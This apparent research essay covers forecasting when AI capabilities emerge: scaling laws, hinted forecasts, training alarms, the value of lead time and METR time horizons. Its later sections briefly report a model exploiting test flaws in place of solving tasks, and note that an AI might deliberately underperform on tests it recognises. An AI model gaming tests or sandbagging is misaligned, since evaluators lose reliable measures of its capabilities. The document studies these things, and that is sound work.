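If a smooth measure underlies a jump, a forecaster who wants to predict when the jump will come has to extend the smooth curve and know which point on it corresponds to a useful ability. In the example above, a model gets half of all ten-token answers right once its chance of getting each token right reaches 0.933. For 100-token answers, it needs 0.993. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent, so the true thresholds may differ.

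Small errors in forecasting the smooth curve can also become large errors in forecasting compute, especially when the curve is flat. In Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the loss on each token, which is −ln p, falls as a power of the model's size. Suppose it falls as a power of training compute in the same way, and that ten times the compute halves it. A forecaster whose estimate of the loss is 10% off will then misjudge the compute needed to reach a given threshold by a factor of about 1.4. If ten times the compute reduces the loss by only a fifth, the same 10% error leads to a misjudgment by a factor of about 2.7.

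This helps explain why Wei and colleagues could not use the steady improvement they found beneath several jumps to predict those jumps. Forecasting from a smooth curve is possible in principle, but it requires measuring the curve accurately, extending it correctly and connecting it to a task that people care about.

### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because they saw jumps on tasks where a model only has to choose between options. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also hides gradual progress. When they switched to the Brier score, which is based on how much probability a model gives to each option, the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models.

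That did not work in every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested copies of models saved at different points in training on two exam-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured both the Brier score and the probability the models gave to the correct answer. On both measures, performance stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, then started to improve.

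*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. The rule divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also finds that performance on tasks such as modular arithmetic still jumps under the alternative scores.

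The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during a single training run. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a better score will always reveal a gradual trend.

### Do downstream scaling laws work?

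Training loss falls so regularly with compute that developers use its curve, called a scaling law, to plan large training runs. A downstream scaling law is a similar curve for a model's score on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before suddenly rising.

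Minor choices researchers made also affected the results. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell erratically in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On another task, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a simple formula to the scores on twelve popular benchmarks:

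−ln Q = A / Cᵅ

In this formula, Q is the accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, C is the training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same fraction. If adjusted accuracy is 10% at 10²¹ operations and 25% at 10²², the formula gives 43% at 10²³ and about 60% at 10²⁴.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

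These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models consistently, which avoided many of the differences in set-up that can distort a trend. When fitting the formula, they also left out every model that scored less than five points above chance, because such low scores were too noisy. Their method therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared. A laboratory trying to predict when an ability will first appear has only low scores of the kind they left out.

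Part of the trouble with small models may come from careless training. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, they found no scaling law for loss. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the models used to fit it had at most 34 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. The researchers warn that extending such a curve compounds small errors. Their results also concern loss, so a forecaster would still have to predict task scores from it.

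In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the training histories of these same models. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks over the rest of the run with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Conventional S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6% of the true results falling within the range that should have contained 80%.

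Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read an expert's solution instead of writing their own. At each token, the researchers recorded measures such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's top choices. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step, given the earlier ones. Using such measures, the researchers forecast accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of existing methods.

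### Giving weak models part of the answer

A more direct way to get information from models that score zero is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give a model part of a correct, worked solution to each benchmark problem, with the final answer removed. This hint is either the opening of the solution or the solution with some words hidden at random. The hint level H is the share of the solution that the model sees, from 0 on the original test to 1 when it sees the whole solution.

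The researchers test several small models at eleven hint levels and fit a single curve to all the results. In its simplest form the curve is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold. The fitted numbers β₁ and β₂ measure how much compute and hints help. The full version also allows accuracy to stay at a floor before rising, and to level off below 100%. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers enter its compute and set H to 0.

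Here is an invented example with β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35.5.

| Training compute | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 8% | 62% |
| 10²¹ | 2% | 27% | 88% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 27% | 88% | 99% |

The three smaller models all score close to zero without hints, so a short test could hardly distinguish them, but their scores differ clearly once they are given hints. In this example, an extra quarter of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute, so the smallest model with the whole solution does as well as a model with 10,000 times its compute and no hints. The researchers can use this relationship between hints and compute to forecast the larger model's performance.

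The main test used Delphi, a public series of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. The largest, trained with 10²³ operations, solves 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast this score to within three percentage points using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth as much compute. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. The forecast was still 12 points too low when they added models trained with up to 10²² operations.

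For that forecast, the researchers needed a stronger kind of hint, because the weaker Delphi models could make little use of a written solution. Those below 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when given the whole solution. The researchers therefore combined each small model's choice of the next token with that of a more capable model that had been given the solution. In this setup, H measures how much weight the stronger model gets.

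Written hints worked better for other model families and harder tests, including competition mathematics. Across all the families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Some of the standard forecasts were far off because almost any curve fits near-zero scores. The standard method used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict a score of nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by three percentage points.

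Making a test easier with hints helps only if the hints leave some of the work to the model. As a check, the researchers gave models the correct answer some of the time, at random. Scores went up, but all the models that had scored zero improved by exactly the same amount, so the new scores didn't show which was closer to solving the problems.

The method needs a specific benchmark and, in the forms tested, a correct solution to every problem. To forecast a dangerous capability, someone would have to write out the dangerous solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests, and they expect it to become harder to build benchmarks that have checked solutions and that the best models have not already mastered. The main comparisons also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they give little indication of how often the method would forecast an ability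 that never appears.

### Luck in a single training run

The method's accuracy depends on averaging over several training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained most of the Delphi models three times, with different random seeds, which determine chance features of a run such as the model's starting values. When they used only one seed for each amount of compute, the average error of their GSM8K forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 percentage points.

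In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied why seeds matter so much. They trained small models with hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At some model sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump if one model landed in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group. With other seeds, the same experiment could produce a smooth curve or a jump at a different size.

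Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model. They replaced the final layers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters with random values, retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions, and repeated this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format and others scored almost nothing. The split remained when they measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time.

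A forecast based only on model size or compute can therefore give no more than a probability for some abilities. A laboratory may train its largest model only once. Even if it knows that 60% of such runs would produce an ability, it has to monitor its own run to predict more accurately whether the ability will appear.

### Warnings during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, would appear in each training run. If a text mentions "Anna Petrova" and later "Anna" again, a model with this ability predicts "Petrova" next. To do this, it has to connect each token with the one before it. Researchers had already found that the part of the model that makes this connection, the previous-token head, forms before induction appears, so Howe used its formation as a warning sign.

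Howe trained 30 small models on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of training. It also ranked the runs in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect ranking. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it came only 50 steps before the ability, when the jump was already under way.

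Howe then fixed a rule in advance that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to new runs. The rule was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten runs in a different artificial language. It would have failed under other changes. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples in each step more than doubled the time between the alarm and induction. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to emergence, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a prediction that induction would emerge at 1.19 times the number of steps before the alarm. A range based on this multiplier was right for all five runs at a previously untested learning rate.

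An alarm must also stay off when the ability will not appear. Howe trained models that could not learn induction, some because their training text contained no repetition and others because they had only one layer. The alarm never went off. But connecting each token with the previous one would also have helped these models little, so this was an easy test for the alarm.

Howe therefore designed a trap language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even in text without repetition. In ten runs that could not develop induction, the alarm went off every time. Howe then changed the alarm to go off only when the previous-token head had formed and the model had also begun to do slightly better on repeated text. The new alarm gave no false warnings in the ten blocked runs. In ten normal runs, it ranked the arrival times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

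Howe could repair the alarm because researchers understand how induction works. Alarms chosen without such understanding did worse in another part of the study, which covered 466 runs of models that memorise their training examples long before they learn the general rule. On an image-recognition task, an alarm tuned to avoid false warnings gave 10,400 steps of notice under normal training, but this advantage disappeared when Howe changed the training method. Another alarm seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it gave false warnings on new runs and had mainly been detecting the change in method.

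These results concern one simple ability in small models, which Howe trained on a single graphics card. The previous-token head also formed before induction in public models from three larger families, but those models did not show whether the alarm can predict when induction will emerge in an individual run. Nobody knows of a precursor for most of the capabilities that worry laboratories. A laboratory also has only one run of its largest model, and no similar run without the ability that it could use to count false alarms.

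If Howe's multiplier did hold for a large model, an ability that emerged 60 days into a training run would set off the alarm on about day 51, giving about nine days' warning. Howe's range for the ability's arrival would be day 57 to day 69. The laboratory would have time to stop the run or restrict who may use the saved copies of the model, but it would need a forecast before the run begins to build a safeguard that takes nine months.

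### Turning errors in compute into months

Forecasts made before a run usually concern compute, while many decisions depend on dates. If the compute used for the largest models grows by a factor g each year, then misjudging the required compute by a factor f means misjudging the date by

12 × ln f / ln g months

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a twofold error in compute equals about 5.5 months. This growth rate is close to the long-run rate of 4.4-fold a year that the research group Epoch AI gives for AI models since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models, which reduces the error to 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold a year for the period since 2020.

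| Error in required compute | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.4 | 2.9 months | 2.5 months | 2.3 months |
| Factor of 2 | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| Factor of 5 | 13.9 months | 12.0 months | 10.8 months |
| Factor of 10 | 19.9 months | 17.2 months | 15.4 months |

Uncertainty about the growth rate matters less here than uncertainty about the compute an ability requires. For example, GPT-3 and LaMDA differed fivefold in the compute they needed for simple arithmetic, which corresponds to a year of compute growth at today's rate.

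The same conversion can roughly translate errors in benchmark scores into errors in compute and timing. On the invented curve in the hinting example, a three-point error near a score of 27% corresponds to misjudging the compute by about 25%, or the timing by less than two months. A forecast 13 points too low, like the standard one for Delphi, corresponds to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 3.5, or the timing by more than nine months. These figures would differ for a benchmark with a steeper or flatter curve.

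Krajewski and colleagues predicted the performance of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting. If a developer could do the same from its largest current model, it could forecast about 14 months ahead at the present growth rate of training compute, but only for abilities that its models already show.

Compute growth may slow down. Training times for frontier models have been growing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If training times then stopped growing and developers did not compensate, which Epoch AI notes they could do by using more chips, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A factor of two in compute would then correspond to 6.5 months of growth.

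For a developer's own models, the conversion can make an error look more important than it is, because compute grows in large steps. Suppose a laboratory's next two models will use 4 × 10²⁶ and 16 × 10²⁶ operations. If it expects a capability at 8 × 10²⁶, it can be wrong by almost a factor of two in either direction and still correctly predict that the capability will arrive with the second model. Perfect prediction would then add nothing to its forecast of which model to protect. If it expects the capability at 5 × 10²⁶, even a modest error could move the arrival to the first model.

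### Later gains and unnamed abilities

A forecast for a newly trained model can become outdated even if the compute used for its initial training stays the same, because developers usually train models further, for example to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the results of this further training in thousands of models. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed for a given amount of initial compute. On four of six benchmarks, an estimate from one period also fitted the models of the next. On difficult mathematics, the best scores for the same initial compute kept rising.

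How much a model gains from further training also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had completed only their main training were already close to the best scores on a test of knowledge, but far below them on mathematics and on following instructions. A forecaster who tested only these models could therefore predict knowledge fairly accurately but expect the other two abilities to appear much later than they would. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training method could raise the achievable scores at any level of compute.

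Some techniques help only models trained with enough computation. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Extra training on instructions worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer, but improved it at 10²³. A developer who experimented only on small models might have given up on either technique and underestimated what a larger model could do with it.

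Tools raise a similar problem. The experiments described here mostly test models on self-contained questions, while developers increasingly let models run programs and carry out long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for such a task could be part of a successful attempt, replayed for the model to finish, but nobody could prepare that hint for a tool that doesn't exist yet.

All of these methods also require someone to name the ability first. Van Adrichem and colleagues' method needs solutions, Patel and colleagues' needs an expert's working, and Howe's needs a known precursor. Training loss is the only quantity that developers can forecast without choosing a task. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, according to research that Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on. A developer can use this to predict a new model's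 abilities if an earlier model has already reached the loss forecast for the new one. If the new model will reach a lower loss than any earlier model, the developer could forecast that loss exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

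## What advance warning adds to testing a finished model

A laboratory that cannot predict its next model's capabilities can still test the model before release, so a forecast is worth only what it adds to those tests. If the tests always detect a dangerous capability as soon as a model has it, a forecast adds only lead time, the time between the warning and the capability's arrival.

Suppose a laboratory needs nine months to build safeguards against a dangerous capability. Releasing the model without them would do $4 million of damage a month, and holding it back would cost $3 million a month in lost business. If the laboratory relies on testing alone, it learns of the capability only when the model is finished. Releasing the model at once would do $36 million of damage by the time the safeguards were ready, so the laboratory holds it back and loses $27 million.

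With six months' warning, the laboratory can start building the safeguards that much earlier and hold the model back for only three months, which saves 18. With nine months' warning, it doesn't have to hold the model back at all and saves the full 27. Further warning adds nothing, because the safeguards would be finished before anyone needed them.

A laboratory can also start building safeguards without a forecast, as Anthropic did in early 2025. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 24 months, and finished safeguards cost 0.5 a month to maintain until the laboratory needs them. A laboratory that starts building today has an average cost of 7, with 4.5 from cases where the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready and 2.5 from maintaining idle safeguards. A perfect forecast made today would save this laboratory only the 2.5, because it cannot start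 building any earlier. The same forecast would save 22.5 for a laboratory that would otherwise have waited for a test result. As with the precautions costed earlier, a forecast is worth much less to a laboratory that already acts well on what it knows.

Evaluators can also gain some lead time by combining tests with a trend. When the outside evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also tried to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months, based partly on the steady improvement it had measured in earlier models. If such a limit were reliable, it would provide the six months' warning that saves 18 in the example.

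### When holding a model back does not help

Holding a model back prevents only the harm that its release would cause. Thieves can still steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and the laboratory's staff may cause accidents by using the model internally. Suppose these two dangers account for half the damage in the example. Holding the model back still costs 3 a month but prevents damage of only 2 a month, so the laboratory does better to release it and accept damage of 36. Six months' warning then saves 24, and nine months' warning saves 36.

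Even a warning just before training began would have some value here. The laboratory could postpone training for nine months, leaving thieves with nothing to steal during that time. This would cost 27 if postponing training also costs 3 a month. A test of the finished model comes too late for this, unless the laboratory is willing to delete the model and train it again.

A laboratory's tests protect the public from a rival's release only if the laboratory is ahead of the rival and shares what it finds. Suppose software companies need nine months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and suffer 4 units of damage for each month they are unprepared after a rival releases the capability. If the leading laboratory warns them five months before the release, they are unprepared for four months and suffer 16 units of damage. A forecast nine months before the release would prevent that damage. If the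 leading laboratory keeps its results secret, the same forecast would prevent 36 units.

The example also assumes that the laboratory cares about harm to outsiders as much as about its own costs. If it counted only half of that harm, it would value the damage at 2 a month and release the model immediately, even though the test had worked perfectly.

### How early a warning needs to come

In the example, each month of warning adds the same value up to the ninth, and further months add nothing. Many real plans are more flexible, and people can revise them as forecasts improve. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) describes the head of a disaster relief organisation who learns on Sunday that a hurricane will reach the coast on Friday. She makes a rough plan at once, knowing that a better forecast will come on Monday and that changing the plan will cost money.

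Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, use a simple model to work out how much such a person gains from accurate forecasts at different lead times. In each period, she chooses a level of activity X, such as the number of staff on a project. The best level, θ, changes over time, and she doesn't know it in advance. Her cost in each period is

½(X_new − θ)² + ½α(X_new − X_old)²

The first part is the cost of being badly adapted to present conditions, and the second is the cost of changing the plan. The number α measures how costly change is in general, and Millner and Heyen consider 3 a fairly large value. Because the change is squared, making it quickly costs more than spreading it out. Hiring 12 people in one period costs 72α, while hiring three in each of four periods costs 18α.

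The best choice is a weighted average of the existing plan and the levels she expects to need in each period from now on. The table gives the formula's weights when each period's costs count 5% less than the previous period's.

| Cost of change α | Existing plan | This period | Next period | Two periods ahead | All later periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 69% | 11% | 2% | under 1% |
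| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

When change is costly, the distant future counts for more, but the existing plan counts for most of all.

Three things affect how much a small improvement in accuracy is worth at each lead time. Distant benefits count for less, which favours short-range forecasts. But people usually know less about the distant future, and early warning lets them adapt gradually and at lower cost, both of which favour long-range forecasts. If nothing else mattered, long-range forecasts would often be worth more.

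However, as a distant event gets closer, an accurate short-range forecast can correct whatever the long-range forecast got wrong. To account for this, Millner and Heyen gave their decision-maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among all lead times. She put most of it into forecasts one to four steps ahead, where a step is the time between forecast updates, and very little into forecasts more than ten steps ahead, even when change was very costly.

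Hurricane forecasts improved at all lead times between 1970 and 2015, and most at the longest ones. Millner and Heyen estimated how much each improvement was worth to people who fit their model. For those with fairly flexible plans, much of the gain came from the smaller improvements in short-range forecasts. Improvements in forecasts beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of the gain, even when changing plans was costly.

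This suggests that a reliable four-month forecast, updated monthly, may be nearly as good as a much longer one for a software company that can move engineers onto security work a few at a time. It applies less well to a safeguard that takes nine months however much the laboratory spends. Millner and Heyen make an exception for decisions with a fixed delay between action and result. The American Economic Association's summary, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crop a couple of months after planting it.

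The model has two other limits that matter for AI. It treats preparing too much and preparing too little as equally bad, but preparing too little is probably worse when a capability is dangerous. It also assumes that the decision-maker cannot affect what she is forecasting. Millner and Heyen think it suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world deciding how much to emit. Similarly, it suits users of AI better than a leading laboratory, whose plans help determine when capabilities emerge.

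### What a test can miss

The discussion so far has assumed that tests detect every capability as soon as it emerges. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when they don't. The model places dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and gives each level u a sensitivity r(u), which measures how readily the tests detect danger at that level. It assumes the tests never give false alarms, so the most severe danger they detect is a lower bound on how dangerous the AI system is.

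If the system's true level of danger is y, the probability that the tests detect nothing above a lower level x is

exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y − x)). The tests then underestimate the danger by about 1/k on average, except at the very bottom of the scale.

In one illustration, danger is rated on a scale from 0 to 10, new systems become one level more dangerous each period, and the evaluators want to know when a system passes level 5.

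| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if they detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | practically 0 | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

Mediocre tests work fairly well if evaluators keep running them at every level, because the next test may catch a crossing that the last one missed. If testing stops soon after the threshold, evaluators have few more chances to detect the crossing. The delay in the bottom row looks shorter than the delay in the second row only because it excludes the many crossings that evaluators never detect.

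Such delays make a forecast more valuable. If each period lasts three months, a delay of 1.5 periods is 4.5 months. The laboratory from the earlier example would release its model without knowing it was dangerous, and the model would do damage of 18 before the tests revealed the danger. The laboratory would then withdraw the model for nine months while it built safeguards, losing another 27. Nine months' perfect warning would prevent the whole loss of 45, but a better test could have prevented 18 of that without any forecast.

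A forecast can also improve the tests themselves. Bova and colleagues point out that evaluators who could accurately predict how dangerous the next system would be should concentrate their tests at that level and just below it. Suppose the next system will be one level above the threshold, and the evaluators have a total sensitivity of 3 to allocate. Spreading it evenly over six levels gives them a 39% chance of detecting the crossing, while putting all of it into the level they predicted gives them a 95% chance.

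Evaluators who can't predict the level of danger have to divide their effort. Bova and colleagues find that if evaluators test only for dangers close to those already detected, they underestimate the danger by more over time, because each new set of tests starts from an estimate that is already too low. If they test only around a distant threshold, they miss the trend towards it, so governments and laboratories may not prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend doing both kinds of testing, and add that evaluators who start late have to spend more in less time. They consider information about future dangers very valuable, especially when new tests suggest that danger is growing faster than before, but they do not calculate its value.

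Nobody has fitted this model to real tests. Bova and colleagues considered doing so but found it hard to infer how sensitive tests are from published results. Real tests can also give false alarms. Competition may make tests less sensitive by leaving evaluators less time, and an AI system that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

METR's "50% time horizon" is the best-known measure of AI progress. To calculate it, METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as that time increases. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the work, not how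 long a model can run by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026, METR extended the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

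The trend is more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed an earlier version of the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A shift of that size equals a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

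Cheating can have a much larger effect. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the tests instead of solving the tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The difference between the lowest and highest estimates corresponds to more than 16 months of progress at the current pace. METR considered none of the three reliable. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which served as a forecast, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

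Testing can also miss abilities that a model would show with more computing time, more attempts or better tools than its testers allow. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some models, so its published results are an incomplete record of when capabilities emerged.

However, even an imprecise test can be much better than a forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. When they tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, they estimated its time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, although it did too well for their tasks to measure it precisely.

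### How little public data forecasters have

A forecaster who wants to predict time horizons from training compute needs both figures for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public data on 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, mostly keep their compute secret. Costa found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one released in 2026. All 35 models with openly available weights had compute estimates, but METR had not published a time horizon for any of them. Because the gaps follow this pattern, a forecaster can't assume that the models with missing data resemble the seven with complete data.

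Most of the audit's measurements also come from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). These results are useful, but they share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all of them. Costa calculates that the data are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally important sources.

A forecaster who joins results from two versions of a test without adjusting for the change could also mistake it for faster progress. Seven models were tested on both the original version of METR's tests and the version that replaced it in 2026. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between versions would require testing about 31 models on both.

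The audit covers a selected sample of models and only public evidence, and laboratories' private records may be much more complete.

### Whether the benchmark date is the one that matters

Even if we could perfectly predict when a model will reach a certain benchmark score, that date could be the wrong one for a decision. A company that wants to hand over important work may need a success rate of 98% or more, which a model reaches later than 50%. A criminal may be able to use a capability much earlier, because 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

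Progress also differs between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks. If both kinds of work improved at today's pace, the visual tasks would trail by about 19 to 24 months. The November update also found a gap in work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A forecast for coding tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be of little help in predicting when AI will be able to choose good research projects.

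Estimating a model's effect on research from its time horizon adds uncertainty, because the effect also depends on how long people spend giving instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes, which the benchmark doesn't measure. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing one uncertain assumption about how time horizons will grow can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

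Suppose the laboratory in the original example knows exactly when its models will reach a benchmark score, but the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive six months before or after that date. If the laboratory starts building safeguards nine months before the benchmark date, it will either have to hold a model back for six months, at a cost of 18, or maintain idle safeguards for six months, at a cost of 3. The average cost is 10.5. If it starts 15 months before the benchmark date, the safeguards are ready in either case, and the average cost is only 3. The laboratory would therefore want 15 months' warning of the benchmark date, although nine months' warning of the capability itself would be enough.

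## Whether past foresight changed what laboratories and governments did

Real laboratories and governments have sometimes had good warning of a new AI capability, but the warning often changed what they did less than the examples of lead time suggest. In those examples, a laboratory that gets nine months' warning uses all nine to build safeguards.

### What OpenAI did with a confident forecast

Language models and image generators improved greatly between 2020 and 2022. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, and some of his colleagues had confidently expected this because they knew of projects under way at the company and elsewhere. In 2022 Brundage concluded that knowing this in advance had not helped them prepare much.

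Much of the work could not start until the models existed. Staff had to study each system to find out what it could do and what risks it carried, some of which they could not have anticipated. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Brundage thought better forecasts of benchmark scores would have made only some of this easier.

Knowing an exact date would probably have helped OpenAI little with its own models, because it largely decided when to train them. It knew less about what people would do with them. Brundage's teams started a programme in which outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models, but they would have wanted such a programme whenever the next model came.

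This is one person's recollection, and Brundage ranked it among his weaker arguments, because failing to remember a case where a forecast helped does not prove there was none. He also limited the point to realistic forecasts, such as expert surveys and projected trends, and set aside the possibility of a message from the future that could convince people whom the existing evidence had not. A perfect prediction that everyone believed would be such a message, so we can infer little from his experience at OpenAI about how persuasive it would be.

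### Forecasts that persuade

Brundage later came to value forecasts mainly as a way to persuade people. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he still thought many policies did not depend on the exact timeline. But he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he now believed most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. If it is urgent, somebody has to show them why in a way they find credible. He gave the example of COVID, which arrived after many warnings that governments should prepare for a pandemic.

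EVPI leaves this benefit out because it covers only decision-makers who already act well. Suppose a ministry resembles the careless laboratory described earlier, which could save 480 on average by taking a precaution it had neglected. If a credible forecast raises the ministry's chance of taking the precaution from 10% to 30%, the forecast is worth 96 on average, about five times the EVPI of 19. The forecast doesn't have to be exact to do this, as long as the ministry believes it.

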